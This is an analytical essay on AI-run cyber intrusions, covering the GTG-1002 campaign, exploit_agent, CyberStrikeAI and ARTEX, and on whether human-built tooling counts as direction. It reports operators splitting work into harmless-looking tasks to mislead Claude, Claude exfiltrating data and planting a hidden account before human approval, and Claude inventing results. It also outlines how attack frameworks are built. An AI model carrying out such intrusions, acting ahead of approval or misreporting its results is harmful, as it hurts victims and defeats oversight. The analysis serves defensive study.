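Nobody wrote an attack framework for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but the spies and criminals behind several other well-documented attacks started with one they had written or taken from someone else. It is hard to establish how much those people decided themselves, because investigators usually see only part of an attack. A company that supplies the model can read the attackers' requests and the model's replies, but it can't see what they did with other software. Investigators at the victim's end find the commands that reached its machines and have to infer who or what chose them. Attackers sometimes leave their own servers open to the internet, which lets researchers read the framework, but that may not tell them whether anyone was watching while it ran.

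### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic, whose model the attackers used, detected the 2025 espionage campaign in mid-September. It spent ten days working out the campaign's extent and banned the accounts involved as it found them. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

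The group wrote its own framework, but most of the custom work connected existing programs, and very little of it created new ways of breaking in. Separate tool servers let Claude run commands on machines set up for security testing, browse websites, analyse code, check whether a suspected flaw was real, and receive a signal when a test attack had worked. The programs behind these servers were mostly standard, so the servers had fairly few decisions built into them, as judged by the five questions about built-in decisions. Claude wrote attack code for particular flaws during the run, and the operators chose the organisations to attack.

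Anthropic gives two examples of how Claude and the operators divided the time. In the first, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours scanning a target, finding and researching a flaw, writing an attack, and later using it to get in and look around. A person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing Claude's findings and approving the exploitation. In the second, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting data from a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving the final choice of data to take.

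The position of the approval gates matters as much as how long people spent at them. The gates let operators control what happened next, but they were a poor check on what Claude had just done. In the first example, the operator approved exploitation after Claude had used a signal from the target to confirm that the attack worked, so some attack traffic had reached the victim before anyone authorised "exploitation". In the database example, Claude had copied password records, created a hidden account for getting back in, and downloaded the results to a "local system" before the operator reviewed anything. If that system belonged to the attackers, the data had left the victim's network before the operator approved taking it.

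It is harder to say who directed the attack between the gates, because Anthropic describes Claude's role in the framework in two ways. In one description, Claude is the orchestrator, which breaks a complex attack into small technical tasks and hands them to other instances of Claude. In the other, Claude is "an execution engine within a larger automated system" and carries out specific actions on the operators' instructions, while separate orchestration logic tracks the attack, combines the results and manages the transitions between phases.

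The difference affects how much discretion Claude had. If Claude decided how to divide up the attack, it did much of the planning. If the group's code determined when each phase was over and what to ask for next, the developers had already done part of the planning. Both descriptions can be true if Claude planned the work within each phase and human-written code moved the attack between phases. That seems the most natural reading, but Anthropic's account doesn't include the code, so outsiders can't trace individual decisions as they can with Incalmo.

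The operators passed the work off as defensive testing, and their framework also limited what Claude knew by presenting each job so that it looked harmless by itself. An instance of Claude that receives a list of passwords to test, without learning the wider operation's purpose, can choose the order of the tests but can't judge whether the operation should continue. Claude still had considerable discretion over how to do the work, though almost none over its goals. Anthropic found that Claude decided for itself which systems to try with stolen passwords and which stolen information was valuable.

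### What "80 to 90 per cent" measures

Anthropic concluded that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign's tactical work independently, based on the speed of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, too fast for a person to have typed or read them individually. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen material and not writing explanations for a human reader.

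This is good evidence that the model ran for long stretches without close supervision, but weaker evidence about who chose the steps, since a script sending a prepared series of requests to a model can also send several per second.

The percentage also depends on what Anthropic counted as work. The 80 to 90 per cent figure covers "tactical" work, which excludes strategic choices such as picking the victims. Anthropic separately estimates that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". The two ranges are shares of different totals, even though they can add up to 100 per cent, and Anthropic does not show how it calculated either one.

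Neither range looks like a simple share of hours. In Anthropic's two examples, people accounted for 3 to 5 per cent of the time if the shortest reviews went with the shortest runs and the longest with the longest. Pairing the longest review with the shortest run gives only about 14 per cent. People may have spent much more time on other parts of the campaign, such as preparing it and checking Claude's false reports, or Anthropic may have measured effort in some other way.

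The figure excludes the work of building the framework. Suppose the group's developers spent 600 hours on it. Spread over 30 targets, that is 20 hours of human work per target, several times as long as Claude spent on either example. With 300 targets, it is two hours per target, and the human share would look much smaller even though the framework would be the same and Claude would be making the same kinds of choices.

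A share of the work, like a count of model calls, also gives no extra weight to important decisions. An operator needed only a moment to decide whether to allow the use of a stolen password, but a refusal could have ended the intrusion. The share also doesn't measure success, because it includes attacks on organisations that the group failed to enter and reports of passwords that turned out not to work.

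Anthropic could measure only what passed through Claude, so its data would not show whether the operators also studied a victim in advance or used another company's model. Anthropic found evidence that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations after the first intrusions had achieved their aims. Anything those teams did without Claude would also be missing from the data. Claude wrote notes on each attack, work that Anthropic calls fully autonomous, and these notes made it easier for people to take over.

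Outside experts disagreed about the account. Live Science concluded from their comments that the campaign was most likely not fully autonomous, but considered even partial automation worrying because it makes large-scale espionage cheaper and makes it less clear who is responsible. Ajao, one of the experts, pointed to "much lower barriers to cyber espionage" because of openly available AI tools, a concern that applies whether the campaign was 80 per cent automated or 40.

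The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Anthropic doesn't claim full autonomy either. It lists Claude's tendency to overstate and invent results as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It does claim that this was probably the first documented cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention at scale. A sceptic can accept every fact in the account and still object to that description, because people intervened at the points where the campaign escalated. The facts themselves are hard to check, since the account gives estimates and examples instead of logs.

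### A theft that ran on written playbooks

An attacker doesn't need to write much software to build a framework. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes a case from the second quarter of 2026, which Google's threat intelligence group made public that September. A suspected criminal, apparently after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built a system of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. The system collected thousands of login details in under six hours. Its traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's addresses.

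The scanning and theft followed preconfigured playbooks written as ordinary formatted text, so someone had decided in advance what the agents should look for and roughly how they should proceed. The agents handled errors and changed the addresses they worked from without an operator. They had substantial independence, but they probably used it mostly to get the playbooks to work, not to choose what to do.

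Written instructions constrain a model less than code does. Incalmo's model can enter a machine only through the researchers' routines, but an agent following a written playbook can misread a step, skip it or find a better one. To determine how closely the agents followed their playbooks, investigators would therefore need to compare the instructions with a record of what the agents did.

The attacker may also have built some of the tooling within the six hours. According to ITPro, the attacker used the chatbot, a simple prompt and the agent instructions to plan, build and execute the campaign in that time. If so, the work before launch took hours at most, whereas experts might spend months on a conventional framework. But the word "preconfigured" suggests that at least the playbooks existed beforehand. The attacker could have written them, copied them or asked a model to write them.

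Mandiant, Google's incident response business, traced the campaign. CyberInsider reports that Google combined Mandiant's investigations with its own tracking of attackers and detections on its platforms. The attacker had deployed the framework on the first victim's cloud systems, which may be why investigators could describe its parts in such detail. The accounts attribute the initial break-in to the attacker and mention the agents only afterwards, so a person may have gained the access that the automated campaign started from.

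### exploit_agent and "no human in the loop"

In September 2026, Google reported that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets. Two months later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said in its subtitle that such activity had crossed "a significant threshold". The main reason was a framework called exploit_agent, which Google described as running with no human in the loop.

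The exploit_agent framework looks for software flaws by studying security patches. A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old and new versions may be able to work out what was wrong. Customers who haven't installed the patch remain exposed. According to Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026), the framework continuously compares popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identifies a likely flaw, it drafts an attack and runs it automatically. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee said this was the first attacker Google had identified that used language models to automate finding the flaw, writing the code and breaking in.

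Google found exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed, along with data stolen from victims. The data suggested that the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, keeping access to hacked websites and removing rival attackers' access. Investigators could therefore examine the attackers' software directly, whereas Anthropic could only infer such software from requests to Claude.

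The server also held evidence of human involvement. Someone had connected the framework to several language models, some run by outside providers and some run locally. The configuration file includes a comment in Russian with instructions to enter the keys, presumably for the AI services, "right here, not in the chat". Google takes the Russian comments as a hint about who developed or operated the framework. The wording also sounds like advice to someone building the software in conversation with a chatbot. If so, a model may have written some of exploit_agent, and "human-written" would be only partly true, though a person still had to set it up and start it.

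The phrase "no human in the loop" is accurate for the steps from a published patch to an attempted break-in. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, gave Information Age a more careful description, of a system set up to get from one to the other "without a person steering each step". Under that description, a person could still have chosen the overall direction, the software to monitor and the sort of victim to attack.

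exploit_agent also divides the work very differently from Incalmo. Incalmo's researchers supplied the attacks and let the model choose a route through the network. In exploit_agent, the sequence of comparing, diagnosing, writing and running is always the same, and the models supply the attack. Its models have less say over the course of an operation than Incalmo's but contribute much more of the technical skill. Calling both systems autonomous hides this.

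It is also unclear how far exploit_agent goes after a break-in. The scripts on the server could do more on a hacked machine, but their presence doesn't show that a model chose when to use them. Google's finding is therefore strong evidence of automated entry, but weak evidence of an intrusion across multiple hosts without human supervision.

In its November findings, Google also describes attackers who used open-source testing frameworks to automate separate steps of an intrusion. One used Cairn, which coordinates several agents, during an attack on the American aerospace sector. Another used a customised platform based on a similar project, PentAGI, to scan organisations in Asia for weaknesses from late August to early October. Neither description implies that the framework ran the whole attack. Google also notes that unrestricted autonomous runs are noisy, which for now makes them easier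 to detect. Attackers who want to stay hidden therefore have a practical reason to keep some control.

People don't always choose the individual victims, even when they choose the type. In an August 2026 campaign against customers of PaperCut, an Australian maker of print management software, the attackers used language models to compile lists of targets and to test known flaws, according to Information Age. The campaign hit hundreds of organisations. The attackers had already limited their targets to users of one product, so compiling the lists may have been mostly a matter of finding out who used it.

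### CyberStrikeAI at an internet provider

Microsoft's *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 1 December 2026) describes an intrusion at an unnamed internet provider. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source platform made for authorised security testing. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the security company ThreatBook bought the platform in late September and discontinued it in late November because attackers were abusing it.

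The intrusion began on a server running a custom web application. The attackers obtained the application's database credentials, and about seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered, they were querying subscriber records, which included names, addresses and telephone numbers. Within 13 minutes they had placed small remote-control programs on three more servers. When the hacked machines couldn't connect directly to the outside, the attackers found one with a different route and sent the others' traffic through it.

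Much of this happened at the same time. Geller (2026) reports in *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms* that the whole intrusion took only a few hours. The attackers also corrected mistakes quickly. They tried different accounts after failed logins, and when a program for reading search results couldn't handle some of the results, they repaired it. They tested one of their tools against a simulated reply before using it.

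CyberStrikeAI's design would explain this behaviour. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes CyberStrikeAI as a platform that breaks high-level objectives into sequences of tool calls, checks the results, and adjusts and retries failed steps without an operator. Its developers built in a general method for persisting with an objective, but did not specify the objective or many of the steps.

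But the platform's features show only what the attackers could have automated. Microsoft linked the hacked machines to CyberStrikeAI because they were communicating with an internet address that displayed its control console. The Hacker News quotes Microsoft's warning that this does not show "how work was divided between the operator and AI capabilities". An operator could have typed one instruction and left, or given a new one every few minutes. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft believes AI sped up the cycle of failure and correction but does not consider full autonomy established.

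The speed suggests automation but doesn't prove it. No person at a keyboard could match the several requests per second seen in the GTG-1002 campaign, but a skilled intruder with prepared tools could conceivably reach three servers in 13 minutes. The overlapping work and rapid repairs are better evidence of automation, although they don't show who set the priorities.

Preparation could also have made the attack look more impressive. Microsoft's timings begin with the first event it observed, and it warned that they exclude any earlier work. It also noticed that, after a quick look at the first server, the attackers concentrated on the parts of the application that handled database access instead of exploring the machine broadly. A model could have picked these as the most promising place to look, or an operator who had already studied the provider could have told it to look there. If an operator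 did, the seven minutes would be weak evidence of the model's ability to find the data by itself.

Microsoft found similar ways of naming tasks, writing commands and rapidly trying to fix failures in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a government organisation, a national rail operator and a retailer. These similarities are reasonable evidence of similar software, but Microsoft could not connect the seven to one operator, console or campaign, and did not confirm that all of them involved CyberStrikeAI. This kind of evidence can suggest that a model wrote the commands, but it does not show what anyone had asked the model to do.

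The operator behind the attack on the internet provider later replaced the CyberStrikeAI console with Hounded, a modified version of another framework, ARTEX. The attackers evidently didn't depend on a single tool or its developers.

### ARTEX, whose author is not the attacker

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, reports that attackers were using it by August. The developer stated that the tool was for authorised testing within defined limits, and took down the original on 8 October after reports of abuse. The FBI's alerts on these attacks use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

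By then the developer could no longer withdraw ARTEX. Copies, altered versions and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO were still circulating, and in early November researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed to the internet. The FBI thinks the number of installations is probably much higher, because many would be behind firewalls or on private networks. Some of the consoles may belong to security testers who installed the software for its stated purpose.

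ARTEX translates goals written in ordinary language into commands, which specialised agents carry out. It has no language model of its own, so whoever installs it must connect one. According to the FBI, attackers most often chose inexpensive models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which were capable enough and showed no noticeable safeguards when requests looked like security testing. At least three parties therefore shape an ARTEX attack before it starts: the framework's developer, the company that trained the model, the operator who combined them and set a goal, and anyone who modified that copy of the framework.

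Only the operator necessarily knows who the victim is. The developer built a general way of attacking networks without knowing about the South Korean financial institutions from which attackers later took the personal information of about 67,000 people. The developer also did not need to know about ConnectWise, a company whose cloud backup service intruders compromised in another attack, gaining access to more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts. In GTG-1002's campaign, by contrast, the framework's makers and users belonged to the same group. The takedown shows that this developer could not stop an attack, though whether a developer can direct an attack without knowing about it is a separate question.

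ARTEX attacks have included many of the difficult parts of a multi-host intrusion. Some went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In the attacks that the FBI reviewed, intruders mapped more than 110,000 entries in a network's directory of users and machines and looked for Windows computers that lacked a particular security product. They moved from one organisation into another through the trusted connections between them. Security software stopped some attempts to reach the servers that control user accounts.

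The alert lists all this as observed ARTEX activity, so it is unclear who or what made each decision. The search for unprotected computers might have come from the model, the operator's instructions or a routine in the framework. Some attacks also used stolen remote-access settings and leaked login details. If an operator supplied these at launch, a person had found the way in before the agents started.

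Attackers' servers are one place to look for such inputs. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, reports that the attackers' servers contained scripts for submitting logins and for trying common passwords against many accounts through intermediary machines. A person could have written these scripts, or a model could have written them in an earlier attack.

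The security company VULONE learned from a single exposed server that one operator had used AI agents to run 66 separate operations against governments and companies in 16 days, reaching 48 systems (*China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*). At about four new operations a day, the operator could have chosen every target and read a summary of each attack, but would have struggled to supervise every step. We would expect this pattern if frameworks reduced human work more during an attack than at its launch.

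### How the official wording compares with the human acts

The descriptions that companies and the FBI have given these attacks, from assisted to autonomous, don't seem to form a scale when compared with what people did in each attack.

| Case | Description | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | "largely autonomously" (Anthropic) | Wrote the framework, chose the targets, misled Claude, approved major steps and checked results |
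| Six-hour theft | An "autonomous" framework (SiliconANGLE, on Google's findings) | Assembled the framework and gave it a prompt; someone or something prepared the playbooks |
| exploit_agent | "no human in the loop" (Riley, on Google's findings) | Connected the models and set up the framework, apparently with French sites in mind |
| CyberStrikeAI | "AI-assisted" (Microsoft) | Ran the console; anything further is unknown |
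| ARTEX | "minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting" (FBI) | Wrote and copied the framework, connected a model and set goals |

Anthropic's phrase describes the GTG-1002 campaign, in which human operators intervened at several important points. Microsoft's description of the attack on the internet provider is the most cautious of the five, but the evidence does not rule out that an operator typed a single goal and let CyberStrikeAI do the rest. That attack could therefore have been more autonomous than the GTG-1002 campaign. Microsoft lacked the evidence to say more, whereas Anthropic had the attackers' exchanges with the model.

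The FBI's description of ARTEX as an "autonomous penetration testing framework" refers to what the software can do. The phrase "minimal human interaction" refers to how much input ARTEX requires, not how closely attackers supervised it in South Korea. An operator can presumably give it more input. The qualification "beyond initial objective setting" also matters, because setting the objective may include choosing the victim.

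The December alert describes a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". This phrase is safer because it would fit even the Morris worm, which made almost no choices. The FBI's signs of AI-run attacks, which include fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered login details, suggest somewhat more than automation. A fixed script can try new passwords as it finds them, but sensible changes to a request that failed unexpectedly are harder to write in advance, so they are better evidence that a model was making choices.

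Investigators cannot tell from any of these signs when a person last gave an instruction. They could tell from complete console records that included the operator's timestamped messages alongside the agents' actions. They could then also see whether the operator named only an organisation or also a server, and whether the agents changed direction after a new message or after a failed command.

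## Arguments for and against counting tooling as human direction

Two people could agree on every message in the complete console record of an intrusion and still disagree about how autonomous the run was, depending on whether they count the months of programming that made hours without human intervention possible. The main argument for counting the programming is that the attack would have failed without it. Those who would leave it out reply that human intruders use other people's tools too, that training a model is also human work, and that a finished tool can be reused with almost no further effort.

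### The argument from dependence

1. A run is autonomous to the extent that the system makes the choices on which the run depends.
2. The tooling's authors made some of those choices.
3. The run would fail without them.
4. So the run is less autonomous than it would be if the system had made those choices itself.

A standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig supports the first premise. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes their view that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns itself. An Incalmo run is less autonomous by this standard whenever its code applies a rule that Singer and colleagues wrote in advance.

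Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings gave a rival definition in 1995. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) quotes it as requiring that agents operate "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and have some control over their actions and internal state. Programming that ended months before the attack is not direct intervention. Someone who uses "autonomy" to mean only independence can therefore reject the first premise, and no further fact about the attack would change their mind. The argument is meant for people who also care about discretion (the choices left open to the system) or self-sufficiency (the competence the system supplies).

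*Towards Self-constructive Artificial Intelligence* (2019) attributes to Russell and Norvig the view that a rational agent should learn what it can to make up for partial or incorrect prior knowledge. This condition is more useful here than a count of lines of code because it covers cases where the tooling's developers were wrong. If Incalmo's search routine overlooks a password in an unusual folder, the model cannot look there itself. A model at a command line could start with the same routine, but if the routine found nothing, it could open the folder and correct the developers' mistake.

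A defender of Incalmo's autonomy might argue that the tooling is part of the system, so the tooling's choices are the system's own. *Raven* (2026) defines an agent this way, as a model combined with a harness that includes its tools, memory and control rules. That definition is sensible for comparing how well agents perform, but a fixed rule in the harness is still not an open choice. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) distinguishes autonomous decisions, which a system bases on its own beliefs about the world and on which option promises the best outcome, from automatic ones, which follow a rule. A vending machine's rule for returning change came from its designers, even though the rule is part of the machine.

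Some of Incalmo's code is hard to place on either side of that line. The routine for taking data out uses what the attack has discovered about the network, so in a thin sense it has beliefs. It also selects the best path, but the researchers chose to judge paths by length.

A different objection to the second premise is that choosing a general method doesn't decide anything about a particular victim. Singer and colleagues designed Incalmo's task agents to be "environment-agnostic", meaning that they get their facts about the network from the software's records during the run. Nobody who wrote them decided that data should leave through a certain web server. This is true, but general rules still determine particular cases. A landlord who forbids pets has already ruled out a future tenant's dog. Similarly, the shortest-path rule determines the path on every network that has only one shortest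 path.

The objection is stronger if it is about how much each rule determines. The landlord's rule against pets leaves a tenant free to do nearly everything else. Incalmo's rules let the model choose which machine to enter and when, but they determine almost everything about how it enters. A note naming the server with the customer records would also determine where the model goes. So the second premise is true of nearly all tooling, but how much it matters varies widely.

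The third premise is the weakest, because an intrusion can depend on something that doesn't direct it. An intrusion also depends on electricity and on the victim's failure to install a patch, but neither the power company nor the victim directs it. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, in ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), compares a model to a car's engine and the harness to its body, chassis and wheels. The comparison explains why attackers need both a model and a harness. It doesn't establish who directs the intrusion, because neither the engine nor the wheels determine a car's destination.

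A defender of the argument could replace the third premise with a stricter one, that different choices by the tooling's developers would have changed the run in some way that matters. Changing the electricity supplier would not change the attack. Replacing the shortest-path rule with one that favours quiet routes would change which machines handled the stolen data and perhaps whether anyone noticed, so by this test the developers directed that part of the run, if only in general terms. But if the library held two exploits that opened the same server equally well, the choice between them would hardly matter, even though the run needed one of them.

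With that change, the argument shows that tooling reduces the model's discretion over the choices the tooling settles. It doesn't show that tooling reduces independence, and it shows a reduction in self-sufficiency only if the model would also have failed with general-purpose tools, which requires a substitution test to determine. Any claim that the run is less autonomous should also specify what it is being compared with. For the models that Singer and colleagues tested without the five high-level tasks, the alternative to a constrained attack was a failed one.

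### The argument from parity

Human intruders have used other people's tools for decades. One example is Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attacks on known software flaws. Few people would say its programmers direct the people who download it.

1. A human intruder who uses Metasploit is still acting independently.
2. A model that uses tooling stands in the same relation to its authors.
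3. Like cases deserve like treatment.
4. So tooling does not make a model's run less autonomous.

Incalmo's design gives the second premise some support. Singer and colleagues modelled it on expert human testers, who think in terms of steps such as gaining entry or taking control of a machine and rely on established tools for the details. Incalmo can draw on Metasploit's library for its exploits. Although other people wrote the attacks in Metasploit, the researchers' survey of attack systems lists it as a manual tool, presumably because its user decides what to do next. By that standard, Incalmo's model is more like the user than the tool.

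The usual reply is that a human could have inspected the tool, replaced it or chosen another. A tester who distrusts a Metasploit attack can read its code and write a better version, while Incalmo's model has to use the routines it gets. But the same difference exists among humans and among models. Many human intruders can't read the tools they run, and they still choose their victims. A model with a command line can often read a tool's code, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote their own program for controlling captured servers. Tooling should therefore be judged by whether the intruder in a given run had the access and skill to do without it.

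It also matters who can change the tools. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), operators can connect any compatible tool server to ARTEX, and investigators have seen it deployed alongside several other attack programs. Being able to choose the tools makes the operator more like the Metasploit user, but it doesn't give the model any more discretion unless the operator also lets the model select and install tools itself.

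Parity weakens further as the tool takes over the planning. Suppose one burglar buys a lock pick, another buys a list of houses with weak locks, and a third hires a planner to specify the house, the hour and the way out. All three act independently, since nobody stops or helps them once they set off. The third has handed over most of the decisions, but he is not a mere instrument, because he chose to hire the planner and can ignore the plan. A model under a strict playbook usually can neither choose the playbook nor ignore it. The user sets the goal, the
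playbook sets the order of the steps, and the model may decide little more than the wording of each command.

The comparison with humans therefore supports treating an exploit library as a tool much more than it supports treating a planning program as one. It can be hard to tell which of these a framework contains. Cisco Talos describes an ARTEX attack in which the operator supplies a target and an objective, a planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. The planner agent runs on whichever model the operator connected, so the model does the planning, within a role the developer wrote. On that description, the parity argument holds up better for ARTEX than the word "framework" would suggest.

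The third premise, about like treatment, conflicts with how people judge these cases. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how much each party caused a theft from hacked bank accounts. In one version a human told an AI to hack the accounts, and in another an AI told a human to do it. The AI that carried out the order scored about 62, while the human who carried out the same order scored in the low 80s. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to refuse.

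This finding is about intuitions, and the participants could be wrong. But it means that the parity argument can't rest only on what everyone would say about a human with Metasploit. If people think a human following orders is freer than an AI following orders, they will want evidence that the AI could have done otherwise.

### The argument from regress

People also did the work of training the model. They selected the text, set the objectives and rewarded some kinds of output over others.

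1. If the human work on which a run depends makes the run less autonomous, so does the work of training its model.
2. Every language model depends on training.
3. So no AI-run intrusion would be autonomous.
4. That is absurd, so prior human work should not count.

One reply is that the result isn't absurd. Russell and Norvig define autonomy as a matter of degree, and a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of it. All models could fall short of full autonomy because of their training, and a model with an attack playbook could fall further short. But this reply requires a way to weigh the training against the playbook. Training takes far more human work than any attack framework, so if they are weighed by the amount of work, the playbook will make little difference to how autonomous a model is.

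A better reply separates attack-specific work from general preparation. Teaching a child to read, for example, does not count as directing a burglary he commits as an adult, even if he reads street signs to find the house. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, offers a close parallel. It tests agents on unfamiliar games without telling them the rules or the goal, and its official leaderboard tries to exclude scores that reflect preparation for the test.

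The benchmark's designers distinguish two kinds of preparation. Task-specific preparation uses knowledge of the games in the test. To show how far this can go, the designers released a harness that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying human moves, without making any decisions. Domain-specific preparation adapts a system to this type of game in general. For example, people may write strategies into the harness or train the model on many imitation games. The designers discount both kinds on the leaderboard because they want to measure the AI's intelligence, not how much human intelligence went into preparing it.

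They also tested how much such preparation helps. In early 2026 they hired researchers to build general harnesses while looking at only three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one. On another game it scored 0 per cent either way. So the human contribution made a very large difference, but only where the harness's strategies happened to fit the game. One would expect roughly the same of an attack framework, depending on whether its developers had foreseen the network it was used on.

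This parallel supports the reply to the regress, but ARC-AGI-3's designers discount specific training as well as specific tooling. Anyone who adopts their distinction therefore can't count every attack tool as human direction while exempting everything in the model's weights.

A model trained for security tasks is a hard case for counting tooling as human direction. Suppose one company writes an action layer that matches each known flaw to an exploit. A second company generates thousands of practice networks and trains its model on them until it can do the matching from a command line. Both have done human work aimed at breaking into networks, perhaps in equal amounts. If such preparation is what makes a run less autonomous, equal amounts should reduce autonomy equally. Yet during the attack the second model has to recognise the flaw, recall or write an exploit, and change its approach if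 that fails, while the first company's model only names a machine.

Whether human-built tooling counts as direction depends on whether it fixed a choice or gave the model the ability to make one, not on whether the work was specific or general. An officer whose military academy trained her for exactly the kind of battle she later fights still commands that battle. If her instructors give her sealed orders for each hour of it, they command part of it themselves.

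Training can also fix a model's choices as firmly as a script would. A company could train a model on one victim's network until it memorised a route, which it would repeat at least until the network changed. Nobody would find that route in the tooling. So whether the human work is in code or in weights is a poor guide to how much discretion it leaves the model. Investigators would find that work much easier to detect in code, which is a practical reason to start there.

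Competence can also move from the tooling into the model over time. Singer and colleagues suggest training models to make better use of the attack graph service so that they explore more of a network, and improving the service itself, which is part of the tooling, to fix another weakness. ARC-AGI-3's designers expect the best general ideas in harnesses to end up inside models. Their example is chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning. It began as a technique that outside researchers wrapped around GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. When an attack technique moves into the model in this way, the tooling becomes shorter and the model becomes more self-sufficient in the sense that it now carries the competence, but no less human work was involved.

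The regress argument therefore refutes the view that all prior human work counts as direction, as well as a simple version of the reply, but not the narrower view that only work that closed off choices in the attack counts.

### The argument from reuse

Tooling is expensive to build and cheap to copy. That suggests another argument for leaving it out.

1. The human time behind each run is the building time, shared among all the runs, plus the supervision that the run itself receives.
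2. If enough runs share the tooling, this total becomes very small.
3. A run that takes almost no human work is autonomous.
4. So tooling in wide use barely reduces the autonomy of any run.

If people spend *H* hours building the tooling and *h* hours supervising each of the *n* runs that use it, the human time per run is *H*/*n* + *h*. The following figures are illustrative and use *H* = 1,000 hours and *h* = 0.2 hours (12 minutes).

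| Runs (*n*) | Building time per run | Supervision per run | Human time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 hours | 0.2 hours | 1,000.2 hours |
| 100 | 10 hours | 0.2 hours | 10.2 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.1 hours | 0.2 hours | 0.3 hours |

Twelve minutes of supervision per run is plausible. Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 campaign describes two kinds of human review, and an attack with one of each would take 7 to 30 minutes of a person's time. With the figures in the table, *H*/*h* is 5,000, so supervision takes more human time in total than building the tooling did once the tooling has served more than 5,000 runs.

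The first premise assumes that the tooling works on every target without changes. If someone has to spend two hours adapting it to each victim, the total per run cannot fall below 2.2 hours, however many runs there are. Real frameworks probably differ a great deal in how much adaptation they need. Incalmo would need new exploits for many real networks, whereas an operator can give ARTEX a new target in ordinary language.

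The problem with the argument is its third premise. Suppose a tool's programmers fixed 40 choices about how an attack proceeds. All 40 apply in every run, from the first to the ten-thousandth. Programming hours can be shared among those runs because the work is done only once, but each decision applies in full every time. If the programmers chose the shortest path for stolen data, all 10,000 victims lose data along that path, so reuse makes the decision more consequential.

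Averaging human time across runs also makes an attack's autonomy depend on how many other runs there are, including later ones. An attack in August would become more autonomous in November because strangers had downloaded the same framework, even though nothing about the attack had changed. Autonomy in any of its three senses should depend on what happened in the run and what people decided beforehand.

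The argument does support the claim that independence matters more when tooling is reused. As *n* grows, the human time per run approaches *h*, the time people spend during the attack, so supervision becomes the main limit on how many attacks an operator can launch. An operator with 40 hours a week could supervise 200 attacks at 12 minutes each, or 800 at 3 minutes each. Reuse doesn't make any run more independent, because *h* was 12 minutes in the first run too.

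The people who contribute *H* and *h* need not know each other. RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from a security operations centre at the University of Texas, describes a lone operator in Zhuhai, China, who put together a working attack system from a model with few restrictions, an open-source framework and published exploit code. Strangers put in most of the building time, so the operator's own share was probably small from the first run. The AI also had wide discretion in the run, but that was because the operator let it choose its own targets.

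Wide reuse can still be indirect evidence of discretion. Cisco Talos links ARTEX both to criminals after money and to groups with ties to China, whose targets range from cryptocurrency businesses to governments and semiconductor companies. One set of built-in decisions can't have covered the particulars of all these attacks, so operators or models must have supplied the rest during or shortly before each run. But this inference holds only if the victims differ in ways that matter to the attack. The Morris worm entered thousands of machines with the same few methods because they shared the flaws it exploited.

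### The same code by a person and by a model

The arguments so far assume that people wrote the tooling. Suppose two frameworks have identical code, but a person wrote one over several months and a model wrote the other in an afternoon, after someone asked for a framework for testing networks and gave no further instructions. The same planner then uses each framework against the same network, and both attacks unfold identically.

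The two runs are equally independent, since nobody intervened in either. The planner also has the same choices in both, because the same code limits them. If the framework sends data by the shortest path, the planner cannot choose another, whoever wrote the rule.

Yet people decided more of the first attack than of the second, because a person chose the shortest path only in the first. The argument from dependence tends to merge the conclusion that the planner was less free with the conclusion that humans directed more of the attack. Code written by a model can make the planner less free without increasing human direction.

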